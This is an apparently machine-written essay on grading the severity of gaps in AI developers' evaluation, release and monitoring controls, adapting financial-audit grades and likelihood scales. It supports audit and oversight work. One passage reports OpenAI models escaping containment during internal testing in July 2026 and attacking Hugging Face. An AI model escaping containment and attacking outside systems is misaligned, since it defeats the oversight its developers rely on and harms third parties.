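# Grading the severity of gaps in AI evaluation, release and monitoring controls

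## What counts as a gap in a control, and what its severity means

A control is a procedure or mechanism that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct an unwanted outcome. Examples include a bank requiring two signatures on a large payment and a company testing a new AI model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it. A gap, which auditors call a deficiency, exists when nobody built the control, when somebody built it badly, or when the design was sound but staff stopped following it. The severity of a gap depends on how likely it is to allow harm and how large that harm would be, whether or not any has occurred.

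Financial auditors have fixed grades for deficiencies, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no agreed equivalent. Companies and legislators have turned to auditors of AI controls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals in the United States alone. The lack of agreed grades has begun to matter because an auditor who finds a gap has to tell someone how serious it is.

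### Where the controls sit

The first control is evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes how to determine whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. For example, testers give the model a practice network, ask it to break in, and record how far it gets.

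Then somebody decides whether to release the model. A typical control at this stage is a written rule that if the model passes a set level of cyber ability, the company holds it back until certain safeguards are in place. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. For the first edition, in August 2024, METR found capability thresholds like this in every policy it studied.

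After release, the developer monitors use. A program might scan conversations for signs that a customer is preparing an attack and flag the account for staff to review.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, relate all three stages to a single harm, a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing a model. The evaluation has to identify the model's offensive ability before deployment, the people who decide on deployment have to weigh that ability properly, and monitoring has to detect misuse in production. Two more controls address the same harm: a safety classifier (a program that blocks dangerous outputs) and a team that responds to confirmed incidents.

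*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if no outside customer ever uses it. The second stage, release, therefore includes decisions to let the company's own staff or automated agents use a new model, as well as public launches.

### Faults of design and faults of operation

A control has a design fault if it would miss the harm even if everyone followed it exactly. It has an operating fault if the design would have worked but a person or machine failed to carry it out. Both faults can occur at every stage, as these invented cases show.

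| Stage | Fault of design | Fault of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testers withhold the coding tools that real users will have, so the model looks weaker than it is | The protocol calls for a rerun on the final version of the model, and nobody reruns it |
| Release decision | The rule sets a threshold but gives nobody the power to stop a launch | The rule requires a sign-off, and the launch goes ahead without it |
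| Monitoring | The monitor reads each message alone and misses an attack spread over many | The monitor raises alerts that no one opens |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer, says internal audit should assess whether controls are "suitably designed and, where relevant, operating effectively". The qualification "where relevant" is useful because auditors can examine the design of an emergency plan that has never been activated, but have very little operation to assess.

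The two faults call for different evidence. Written procedures show an auditor how a company intends a control to work. Gomez and colleagues explain that to learn whether it does work, the auditor needs interviews, walkthroughs, incident records and often system logs. They cite METR's review of how OpenAI tested whether an adversary could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to dangerous levels of ability. METR worked from documentation about the method, without the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), so it could give assurance only about the method. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor who read only the documents would have correctly found no gap in the design but missed the gap in practice.

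Deciding whether a control is missing is harder, because it depends on which controls the developer should have had. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer against its own stated policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. Any of these can reveal a missing control, but none determines how serious its absence is. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, failing to test for that risk is a gap, and possibly a very serious one, even if the developer never promised to test. A developer can also breach its own policy without causing any harm, for example by filing a report two days late.

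### An evaluation stops nothing by itself

A classifier that blocks working attack code can stop harm at the moment of misuse, while an evaluation produces a finding that someone reads before making a decision. A finding that wrongly clears a model leads to damage only if the model has the ability the test missed, a correct finding could have changed the decision, and the safeguards released with the model fail to stop the misuse.

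Under the condition about the decision, the severity of a gap in one control depends on the other controls. A developer that applies its strictest safeguards to every new model as a precaution loses little when a test misses something, because a correct result would have led to the same safeguards. A bad evaluation also does no damage at a developer that would launch whatever the tests showed, but only because the developer's release rule is worthless, so a grader should assign the severity to that rule. If the developer later repairs the rule, the flaw in the evaluation starts to matter, even though the evaluation hasn't changed. A grader should therefore write down the assumptions about other controls that each grade rests on.

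A law can create the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a deployment, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway, so a late evaluation would do about as much good as none. The paper concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out.

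Gaps in evaluation cause damage indirectly, but the damage can be very large. Companies use evaluation results to choose how much protection a model gets, so a single wrong result can leave the classifier, the monitoring and the security around the weights too weak at the same time. Gomez and colleagues make a related argument for auditing at the model level, which they see as a point of high leverage with effects that spread across deployments.

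A grader can't tell which sort of control something is from the stage at which it sits, either. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment during internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Containment is a safeguard, and it can fail even when the test inside it is accurate. Monitoring also includes both sorts of control. A monitor that cuts off an account stops harm directly, while one that sends an alert depends on a person to read it and act.

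### Things that resemble a gap

The attack on Hugging Face was an incident, an event with a date. A gap is a condition, and it can last for years without producing any event. The weakness in the containment was there before a model exploited it and would have deserved a severe grade on the day before the attack. Incidents are good evidence that gaps exist, though not proof. Classifiers have measurable rates of missed cases, and a developer may have known the rate, judged it acceptable and put other controls behind the classifier. One harmful answer that slips through is then an incident in a system working as intended. (A critic can reply that the developer accepted too high a rate, which would be a fault of design. That argument is about the rate, and the single answer adds little to it.)

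A software vulnerability is a flaw in a particular piece of code or configuration that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a server holding model weights runs an outdated program with a known vulnerability. The gap is whatever allowed the vulnerability to remain, perhaps that nobody has the job of installing updates. An engineer who patches the server removes the vulnerability but not the gap. Similarly, a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer what it should refuse) resembles a vulnerability, and having no process for finding and closing jailbreaks is a gap.

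Risk is the possibility of harm. Auditors call the risk that exists before a company installs any controls inherent risk. Some risk usually remains afterwards, and this is called residual risk. A gap in a control is one reason why the residual risk is higher than it needs to be. A model with strong cyber abilities may carry a large inherent risk and have no gaps in its controls, while a less capable model may have several.

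Severity is also different from repair order. A company decides what to fix first based on severity, but also on cost, how long the work takes and what else has to wait for it. It may sensibly start with a minor gap that an engineer can close in ten minutes, and a severe gap in an evaluation may stay open because no one yet knows how to measure the ability being tested. If a grader lowers a gap's severity because the repair is expensive, the board will read that the gap is moderate when it should read that the gap is severe and the company cannot fix it this year.

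The auditor's confidence is also separate from a gap's severity. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much certainty an audit provides and how far the auditors relied on the company's own statements. An audit at any level can find grave gaps or only minor ones. Thin evidence should make the auditor less certain about the likelihood of harm, but it doesn't justify choosing the milder grade.

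### Severity and maturity

Severity is perhaps easiest to confuse with maturity. A maturity score rates how developed a practice is, usually on a scale from improvised work, through documented procedures, to procedures that the organisation measures and regularly improves. Reviewers like these scores because they can use them to compare companies and do not have to estimate harm.

Maturity ladders don't measure how severe a gap is. A small developer's monitoring might consist of one engineer who reads logs once a week. That practice is immature, but the gap is slight if the model can do little damage. A large developer might have a well-staffed, documented and peer-reviewed evaluation programme in which one wrong setting makes a highly capable model look harmless in the cyber test. The programme would score high on almost any maturity ladder, yet the gap could be among the worst a reviewer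 ever finds.

Averaging a company's scores on several practices makes matters worse, because excellent board oversight can then offset absent monitoring. In practice, one control makes up for another only if it would catch the same harm, and auditors call this a compensating control. Tight security around the weights, for example, does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model through the ordinary service. Counting written commitments has a similar problem. METR's comparison helps a reader find which elements a company's policy lacks, but a tally of those elements would measure how complete the policy is, not what harm each omission could let through.

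The maturity of a practice affects the severity of a gap only by changing the estimated likelihood of harm, not the size of the harm. When a practice is improvised, a reviewer has reason to suspect other gaps that nobody has found, and to expect that a repaired gap will come back.

### Grades without a rule

The appendix to the paper by Gomez and colleagues contains sample tables that show how easily people can assign grades without a method. Gomez and colleagues describe the samples as "illustrative examples, rather than complete or factually accurate ones", and their paper is about how to set up an audit department, so it would be unfair to criticize them for the numbers. The tables are useful here because a real board might well receive something similar.

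One is a risk register with five entries. A catastrophic cyberattack through outside misuse, theft of model weights by a state, and assistance with weapons of mass destruction each score 15. A dangerous capability evaluation that fails to identify a material capability scores 10, and internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. The register gives no scale. According to the appendix, organisations typically rank risks by likelihood and impact, so each score could be the product of two ratings on five-point scales (3 × 5, 2 × 5 and 2 × 4), but this is a guess.

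A scale alone would not fix the problem with the 10. The register lists a missed capability as though it were a separate harm from the cyberattack and the weapons assistance, but it is one of the ways those harms come about. The 10 may be the share of those harms that would result from a failed evaluation, in which case the 15s already include it and adding up the column counts it twice. Or it may reflect some other consequence, such as a breach of the company's safety policy, and then the figures do not measure the same thing. The 10 also seems to conflict with the sample audit plan a page later, which schedules the cyber evaluation first, for 100 days of work, and gives "highest residual risk" as part of the reason. The two tables agree if the plan ranks each control by the harm it guards against, but readers have to infer this.

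In the sample audit finding, which concerns monitoring and response, incident logs did not contain enough of the conversations for investigators to work out what had happened, because the company's standard retention rule had deleted key data before the investigation began. The sample rates the finding "Medium" and recommends keeping the logs of flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days.

By the distinctions above, this is a design fault, because the retention rule worked as written. Logging is also one of the controls that inform decisions. It doesn't stop attacks, and losing logs does damage when investigators can't find the cause of an incident and it happens again. A grade would therefore depend on how often investigations need data older than the rule preserves, whether another system keeps a copy, and how bad a repeat would be. The sample finding could equally describe a case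 where the likely repeat is a rude chatbot, for which "Medium" looks too high, or one where it is a second attempt at a cyberattack on a power grid and no copy exists, for which "Medium" looks much too low.

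## The three grades used in financial audit

Auditors of financial controls at US public companies share a rule for grading the problems they find, so an auditor who found deleted records could not simply rate the problem "Medium". In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess whether its controls over financial reporting work, and its outside auditor to attest to the result. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for these auditors, published a grading scheme in 2004 and revised it in 2007, after the audits had proved more expensive than expected. The current version is *AS 2201*. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 change a paragraph on planning and add one at the end, but do not change the grading rules.

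These controls guard against misstatements, meaning wrong or missing figures and disclosures in a company's financial statements. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

### What each grade means

A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let managers or employees, doing their ordinary jobs, prevent or detect misstatements in time. The PCAOB counts a missing control as a design deficiency. It also counts a control as deficient in operation when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so properly, even if they complete every step.

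The most severe grade is a material weakness, which is one or more deficiencies that together leave a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting, usually the board's audit committee.

| Grade | Test | What the auditor must do |
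|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | Reasonable possibility that the controls miss a material misstatement | Tell management and the audit committee in writing, and give an adverse opinion on the controls |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe, but deserves the attention of those who oversee reporting | Tell the audit committee in writing |
| Any other deficiency | A control does not prevent or detect misstatements in time | Tell management in writing, and let the audit committee know |

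One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion, however many other controls work well. The scheme therefore avoids the averaging that makes maturity scores misleading.

The middle grade is defined by who ought to hear about a fault, with no estimate of the fault's likelihood or size. The 2004 definition included both. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the predecessor of the current text, a deficiency was significant if there was a more than remote likelihood of a misstatement that was "more than inconsequential". This wording replaced an older definition that left the matter entirely to the auditor, which the Board objected to because nobody could ever question a judgment made on that basis. Three years later, the Board largely returned to the older approach. The PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals* explains that the 2004 approach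 had relied on auditors to make difficult decisions about "abstract phrases". But the Board's 2004 objection still holds, and an AI developer that copies the middle grade should expect disagreements about it that the text can't settle.

Auditors have to grade every deficiency they find, but they only have to search for material weaknesses. The PCAOB therefore tells them not to issue a report stating that they noted no lesser deficiencies. If an AI audit has the same scope and its report mentions no smaller gaps, readers should not assume there are none.

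### From a fault to a grade

The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, from 2004, included worked examples that the Board left out of the 2007 revision. They use the older wording, but they are still the clearest illustration of how the grading works. In one, a company's business units constantly transfer money and goods to one another. Company policy requires the units to compare their records of these transfers every month and explain any differences, but nobody makes sure that they do, and these reconciliations are often late.

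The auditor first considers whether it is reasonably possible that a misstatement would get past the company's controls. Under the current text, the auditor can answer without giving a percentage. Several risk factors bear on the answer:

- the nature of the accounts involved
- how easily someone could lose or steal the asset
- how much judgment it takes to arrive at the amount
- whether the control depends on other controls or duplicates them
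- how the deficiencies interact
- what the deficiency could lead to in future

The auditor next considers the size of the possible misstatement, looking at the amounts that the faulty control covers and the volume of transactions in the current and future periods. The PCAOB notes that a company generally can't overstate an account by more than the recorded amount but could understate it by more, and that a small misstatement is often more probable than a large one. Small amounts can also add up to a material weakness, as in another of the 2004 examples, where sales staff gave customers unrecorded discounts that were individually insignificant but material in total.

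In the mild version of the business-unit example, no single transfer is material and most just move cash between units. In the serious version, individual transfers are often material, and they include shared research costs and stock that one unit sells to another at a profit.

The auditor then looks for compensating controls. If managers investigate selected large differences every month and check whether operating expenses look reasonable, they should catch a material error but may miss smaller ones, so the auditor grades the missing reconciliations as a significant deficiency. If managers have no alternative way to investigate large differences, and these keep appearing, the auditor grades the missing reconciliations as a material weakness.

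A compensating control has to be precise enough to do the job. The PCAOB requires it to work at a level that would prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. In a further example from 2004, sales staff frequently rewrite contract terms in ways that affect when the company may record revenue. Managers review profit margins every month, but margins differ so much from one contract to the next that an error would be hard to notice. The review exists and managers carry it out, yet it doesn't lower the grade. (Material errors had already occurred in that example, which made the likelihood easier to judge.)

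Compensating controls can lower the grade by making a misstatement less likely. When the PCAOB explained the 2004 standard, it responded to companies that feared they would have to repair faults they had knowingly left alone because repair cost too much. The Board observed that companies making such decisions usually rely on another control that works. If that control is effective, the chance of an undetected misstatement may well be remote, which lowers the grade regardless of what the repair would cost.

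The auditor also has to consider together all the deficiencies that affect the same account, disclosure or component of internal control, which can raise the grade but not lower it. The PCAOB gave the example of a company with three significant deficiencies. It had not properly separated duties over access to certain systems, it had recorded several transactions wrongly, and it was slow to reconcile the accounts in which those transactions appeared. The wrong entries were immaterial even in total. But all three deficiencies affected the same accounts, so errors could enter those accounts and remain there, and together the deficiencies amounted to a material weakness.

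Finally, the auditor checks the grade by asking what level of detail and assurance would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs" that the company records its transactions properly. Under the current text, if the deficiency might prevent such officials from being satisfied, the auditor must treat it as an indicator of a material weakness. This test became stricter in 2007. According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the draft classed a deficiency that would prevent prudent officials from having this assurance as at least a significant deficiency. The final version changed "would" to "might" and made such a deficiency an indicator of a material weakness, the higher grade. The test can raise a grade, but nothing in it allows an auditor to lower one because a prudent official would be unconcerned about the deficiency.

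### Remote, reasonably possible, probable

The likelihood terms come from the accounting rules for contingencies, which are situations, such as lawsuits, where a company may lose money. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, defined three terms in a statement that the PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* reproduces in part. An event is probable if it is likely to occur, remote if the chance is slight, and reasonably possible if the chance is "more than remote but less than likely".

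These terms determine how a company accounts for a possible loss. If the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company deducts it from income at once. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company discloses it without deducting it. In the statement's example, a company in a tax dispute will probably have to pay $2 million and might have to pay $8 million more. It deducts the $2 million and, if the further loss is reasonably possible, discloses the additional exposure.

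For a material weakness, "reasonable possibility" covers both reasonably possible and probable events, so the important boundary is between remote and reasonably possible. The definitions give no numerical threshold for that boundary. Deloitte's *1.2 History of Guidance on Contingencies* notes that the current accounting glossary has none either, so companies use their judgment.

The PCAOB has changed its wording for this boundary without meaning to move it. Before 2004, a material weakness was a fault that left the risk of a material misstatement above "a relatively low level". The PCAOB replaced this with "more than remote", hoping that terms auditors already knew from accounting for contingencies would produce more consistent grades.

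In 2007 the PCAOB replaced "more than remote" with "reasonable possibility", explaining that some auditors and companies had taken the old phrase to mean something significantly less likely than a reasonable possibility. The two phrases describe the same threshold by definition, as the Board agreed, but it expected the new one to be clearer. Commenters on the draft disagreed about whether the change would save any work, and several pointed out that it did not raise the threshold. The law firm Cooley reported a related complaint that the 2004 definitions could lead auditors to worry about hypothetical situations that had never occurred and were not very likely to.

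This history is a reason to worry about using the same words for AI. The auditors who misread "more than remote" were trained professionals, and their own field had defined the term decades earlier. Graders of AI controls would start without that training or experience, and almost every harm they consider would be one that has never occurred.

### Faults without errors, and errors as evidence

The current standard states that severity does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, so a company can have accurate accounts and a material weakness in the same year. An auditor also cannot conclude that a control works just because no errors have turned up. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test the control directly, although a clean record can influence how much testing the auditor does.

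Auditors have found this rule hard to follow. Some commenters on the PCAOB's December 2006 draft noted that auditors often identified material weaknesses only after someone had discovered a material misstatement. Others said that auditors do identify material weaknesses when no misstatement has been found. Auditors can defend a finding to management much more easily when it rests on an actual error than on a possible one.

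Although an error is not necessary for a material weakness, some facts are strong enough evidence to count as indicators of one by themselves. The current text lists four:

- senior managers have committed fraud, even if the amount was immaterial
- the company has reissued earlier financial statements to correct a material misstatement
- the auditor finds a material misstatement in circumstances that suggest the company's own controls would have missed it
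- the audit committee does not oversee financial reporting effectively

Fraud by senior managers is on the list whatever the amount, presumably because they can override other controls. Even a small theft by a chief financial officer is a reason to doubt every figure that officer approves.

An auditor can find an indicator on the list and still conclude that there is no material weakness, and a fault that isn't on the list can be a material weakness. The PCAOB introduced the list in 2004 partly out of concern that auditors had sometimes found material weaknesses and not reported them as such. At that time it called the items "strong indicators" and treated each as at least a significant deficiency. When the Board revised the standard, some commenters wanted it to drop the list because auditors were overlooking faults that weren't on it, and at least one thought several of the items should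 always be material weaknesses. The Board kept a shorter list and gave auditors more discretion.

Companies and auditors who commented on the October 2003 draft of the 2004 standard warned that the indicator about errors found by the auditor would lead managers and auditors to argue about who had found a mistake first. Several companies said they would make the auditor wait until they had finished their own checks. The current wording leaves less to argue about, because the test is whether the company's controls would have found the error at all.

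### Controls that other controls depend on

A company's accounting software may calculate interest or block payments above a limit. Auditors call these automated steps application controls. General IT controls govern who can change or access these programs and how the computers run. A weakness in a general IT control does not by itself put a wrong number into the accounts. For example, if any programmer can alter the interest calculation without approval, the accounts stay correct until somebody introduces an error.

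The PCAOB has no separate rule for grading these weaknesses, but it requires auditors to consider whether controls are interdependent, and it lists reliance on general IT controls among the factors that affect a control's risk. The grade therefore has to depend on the controls that rely on the faulty one. An auditor can list those controls, work out which misstatement each guards against, check whether anyone could have changed them unnoticed, look for other controls that would catch the resulting error, and then apply the ordinary test to the remaining risk. Loose access to travel expense software may be a minor deficiency, while equally loose access to the program that values a bank's loans could be a material weakness.

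The rule on repeated testing shows the same dependence. An auditor may accept that an automated control still works, without repeating last year's tests, if the general IT controls are effective and the control has not changed since the last test. If the general controls are weak, the auditor cannot skip those tests. Even an unchanged program may depend on data that someone can corrupt, such as a table of interest rates.

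A capability evaluation is the closest AI equivalent of a general IT control, because its faults also do damage only through what depends on it. A grader can trace them in the same way. Suppose a developer discovers that a wrong setting cut short every attempt in its cyber evaluation. Two decisions relied on the result. The first was how strict to make the safety classifier, and the developer had already chosen the strictest version as a precaution. The second was to let the company's own automated agents use the model without close monitoring, because it had seemed harmless. The fault did not affect the first decision, so the grader should base the grade on the harm those agents could do.

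The PCAOB considers the shortcut in its rule about repeated testing especially effective for purchased software that the buyer cannot modify. AI models are different, because developers often continue to train them. A developer that evaluates one version and releases another can't assume that the old result still applies.

The parallel has a limit. When the controls over program changes are weak, an auditor can still check the interest calculation directly by recomputing it. When a model's evaluation is weak, a safety classifier may pass all its own tests and still not be strong enough for the model it protects, because the evaluation was supposed to establish how strong the classifier needed to be.

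### The definition rewritten for AI

Replacing material misstatement with material harm gives this definition:

> A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, in a developer's controls over evaluation, release and monitoring that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent a material harm or detect it in time to stop it.

The two lower grades follow the same pattern. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but deserves the attention of whoever oversees the developer's AI risks, and a deficiency is any fault in a control that allows harm. There is no agreement yet on when harm from AI counts as material, so the definition of a material weakness remains incomplete.

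The words "early enough to stop it" are a deliberate addition. In accounting, detecting an error is as good as preventing it if an employee corrects the figure before the company publishes its accounts, because no investor ever relies on the wrong figure. But a monitor that detects a cyberattack the day after it shut down a hospital has not prevented any of the harm. Detecting the attacker's preparations would be much closer to the accounting case.

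The rule that severity depends on potential harm applies well to AI. It may matter more there, because the worst harms have not happened and a grader who waited for one would be too late. The rule against trusting a clean record also applies. If a developer has found no serious misuse in the year since a launch, there may have been none, or the monitor may have missed it. Testing the monitor directly, for example with staged attacks, can help show which is true.

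Aggregation also works if graders combine gaps that lie on the same route to harm, as auditors combine faults that affect the same account. For example, a developer's evaluation might slightly understate a model's cyber ability, its staff might not read alerts at weekends, and its account checks might let banned customers return under new names. Each gap on its own might be a significant deficiency. Together they would give an attacker a more capable model than the developer realises, two days a week of unwatched use, and a way back in after a ban.

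Compensating controls can lower a grade in AI too, but graders need to check that the controls are precise enough to catch the failures that matter. In accounting, a manager who investigates only the largest differences between accounts can offset a missing reconciliation, because material errors tend to be large. The most dangerous misuse of a model, however, may involve very few messages. A review of the busiest user accounts would find a spammer who sends a million messages but miss someone who sends a dozen to get help with one step of making a weapon, so it would not compensate for a faulty weapons classifier.

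Some of the audit indicators have equivalents in AI. Senior managers might misreport test results, or a developer might have to withdraw a published safety evaluation because it was wrong. An outside tester might find a dangerous ability in circumstances that suggest the developer's own controls would have missed it. These facts could reasonably lead a grader towards the most severe grade, but as in audit, the grader would still have to weigh them as evidence and reach a conclusion.

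The prudent-official test is harder to transfer to AI. Financial officials share accounting principles and long experience of what proper records look like, and AI developers have little comparable. The phrase "in the conduct of their own affairs" is also a problem, because the victims of an AI-enabled attack may have no connection with the company, and an official who is prudent about its affairs might accept a risk that falls mainly on strangers. For AI, the test would have to be based on a prudent person who could be among those harmed.

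Other parts of the scheme depend on features of accounting that AI lacks. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with bank statements, count the stock in a warehouse or redo a calculation. AI evaluators have no comparable record of what a model can do. A second evaluation may give a different answer from the first, but it could also be wrong. Someone grading AI controls will often be unsure whether a control failed at all, let alone how serious the failure was.

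AI harm also has no obvious maximum. A company generally cannot overstate an account by more than the recorded amount. Understatements can be larger, but the size of the business gives the auditor a sense of scale. A model's revenue is a poor guide to the damage that one customer could do with it.

The definition of a material weakness sets separate thresholds for likelihood and size, so a very large harm cannot make up for a low likelihood. Suppose a gap leaves a slight chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. Accounting standards define "remote" as slight, and a remote chance falls short of a reasonable possibility, so the gap would be at most a significant deficiency. A gap with a reasonable possibility of a harm just large enough to be material would get the top grade. This ranking is hard to defend, and a workable AI version would need to lower the required likelihood as the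 possible harm grows, which the phrase "reasonable possibility" doesn't allow.

Companies also publish their accounts on a schedule, so "in time" has a fairly clear meaning in financial audit. The auditor's opinion on the controls applies to a single date, normally the end of the year, so managers who replace a faulty control early enough for the auditor to test the new one can still receive a clean opinion. This would be too generous for AI, because a monitor that failed in March and worked again by December may have let a customer obtain dangerous help in between, and a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. A grade for an AI gap should therefore include the dates when the gap was open and how long afterwards it could still lead to harm, even if the developer has since repaired it.

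## What the likelihood of a gap refers to

The audit definition of a material weakness requires a "reasonable possibility" that controls will miss something, so a grader has to know which possibility to judge. Suppose a reviewer finds that a classifier lets through some requests for attack code, and rates the likelihood "low". The reviewer could mean that customers rarely ask for attack code, that the classifier rarely misses these requests, that account monitoring usually catches what the classifier misses, or that the code rarely works well enough to cause damage. For the same gap, one of these likelihoods can be high while the others are low.

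### Four quantities in one score

Multiplied together, the four quantities give the number of harms to expect in a period:

> expected harms per year = D × F × L × H

D (demand) is the number of times a year that the control has to act. F (failure) is the share of those times when it fails. L (later controls) is the share of those failures that every later control also misses. H (harm) is the average number of harms that follow from each failure that gets past everything. The factors look different for a control that blocks harm directly and one that informs a decision:

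| | Classifier that blocks attack code | Evaluation of cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| D | Requests for attack code in a year | Dangerous models tested in a year |
| F | Share of them the classifier passes | Share of them the evaluation wrongly clears |
| L | Share of those that monitoring also misses | Share of those released with safeguards too weak for them |
| H | Attacks per request that gets through | Attacks per model released this way |

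H can be far greater than one for an evaluation. A classifier failure lets one request through, but if an evaluation wrongly clears a model, the developer may offer it to millions of customers with weak safeguards. A grader who infers a low likelihood because a company tests only six models a year is therefore considering D but not H.

L is also easy to get wrong, because it is the later controls' miss rate on cases the first control has already missed, not their miss rate on all cases. A monitor may catch 90% of all harmful requests but far fewer of those the classifier missed, since wording that gets past one program often gets past another.

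The product is an expected count, so a grader who needs a probability has to convert it. If harms occur independently and the expected number is N, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N). An expected 0.01 harms a year means about a 1% chance of at least one that year, and an expected three means about a 95% chance.

### Per query, per attack, per year

At a failure rate of one in a million queries, a person who sends a single query is very unlikely to see a failure, but a company that answers a billion queries should expect 1,000. Two graders could therefore rate the likelihood of the same gap "very low" and "very high" if one considers a single query and the other considers all of the company's queries.

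The choice of denominator matters as much as the volume. Suppose 10,000 of those billion queries are requests for help with an attack, and the classifier misses 1,000 of them. Its failure rate is one in a million across all queries and 10% across the attack requests. A developer could truthfully publish either number. The product is valid only if F uses the same unit as D, and for a misuse control the sensible unit is usually the harmful request.

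The likelihood also depends on the period it covers. A gap with a 2% chance of leading to harm in any one year has about an 18% chance over ten years. A one-year period may be long enough for a model that the company will soon withdraw, but not for one whose weights it has published.

### What common scales measure

NIST, the US standards institute, separates some of these factors in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for computer security. Assessors first rate how likely an attack or accident is to happen, which corresponds to D. They then rate how likely it is to do damage if it happens, which combines F, L and H, and look up the overall likelihood in a table. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates the method with attacks meant to knock a website offline. The assessor estimates how often attackers will try and how often an attempt will cause downtime.

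For accidents, NIST defines likelihood ratings in both words and frequencies. "Very high" means almost certain, or more than 100 times a year. "Moderate" means somewhat likely, or one to ten times a year. The words and frequencies don't match. An accident that happens five times a year on average is more than 99% likely to happen at least once in the next year, but NIST calls it "somewhat likely". For attacks, NIST uses only words and gives no time period, so an assessor can rate an attack "almost certain" without saying by when.

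The top band is also too wide for a service with a great many users. If 1% of accidents of some kind do damage, an organisation with 101 accidents a year should expect about one damaging accident, and one with a million should expect 10,000. If an assessor rates damage from such an accident as "highly unlikely", both cases have a "low" overall likelihood in NIST's table. NIST explains in a footnote that the result is a "likelihood score" based on evidence, experience and judgment, not a likelihood in the statistical sense. It expects organisations to adapt the scales, and an AI developer would need to add several bands at the top.

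Medical device makers can divide the chain at a different point. Their risk management standard, ISO 14971, separates the probability that a hazardous situation occurs from the probability that the situation leads to harm. The second is H, and the first covers everything before it. *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an anonymous question about this split on a professional forum, notes that the industry has conventionally used a single probability.

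The financial audit test covers the whole product at once because it considers all of a company's relevant controls together. That makes it the best model for a final grade, but it does not help a grader identify which factor a disagreement is about.

Other schemes avoid estimating D. Censinet, a healthcare risk management vendor, cites February 2026 guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a cyber incident from historical data. Censinet recommends scoring exploitability instead, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness. This is close to F for someone who is already trying. Agent J, a forum user revising a device company's procedures, describes a more drastic rule in the software guidance IEC 80002-1, under which a company judges the risk of a software anomaly by severity alone. That would be a defensible starting point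 when there is no basis for any estimate. As a general rule for AI, it would give the same grade to every gap that could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, even those with three good controls behind them.

### What people hear in "unlikely"

Most scales use words, and readers attach very different numbers to them, as some auditors did with "more than remote".

Psychologists have studied the same problem in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed American volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended and varied widely, partly in line with their views on climate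 change. Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 2014 with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and found the same shift towards 50%.

In both studies, readers who saw the numerical range beside the term in the sentence itself gave answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and distinguished better between the terms. In the first study, the improvement did not depend on the reader's ideology. The participants were laypeople reading about the climate, so the effect on professional graders could be smaller, but printing the numbers takes almost no effort. It lets readers see what the estimate was but does not improve a bad estimate.

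The IPCC's ranges would be too coarse for AI. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, but over a billion queries, a model that fails once in a thousand would fail about a million times, and one that fails once in a billion would fail about once. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace and recommends broad bands, for example one for each order of magnitude. An assessor who can't defend "one in 4,000" may still be able to defend "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 harmful requests", which also specifies that the rate is per harmful request.

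### What a clean test shows

Graders often have to estimate F from tests in which nothing went wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule to surgeons, who have the same difficulty when no patient has yet died from an operation. If an event has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The paper credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983.

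The rule follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if a control fails with probability p on each trial. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%. A control that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty.

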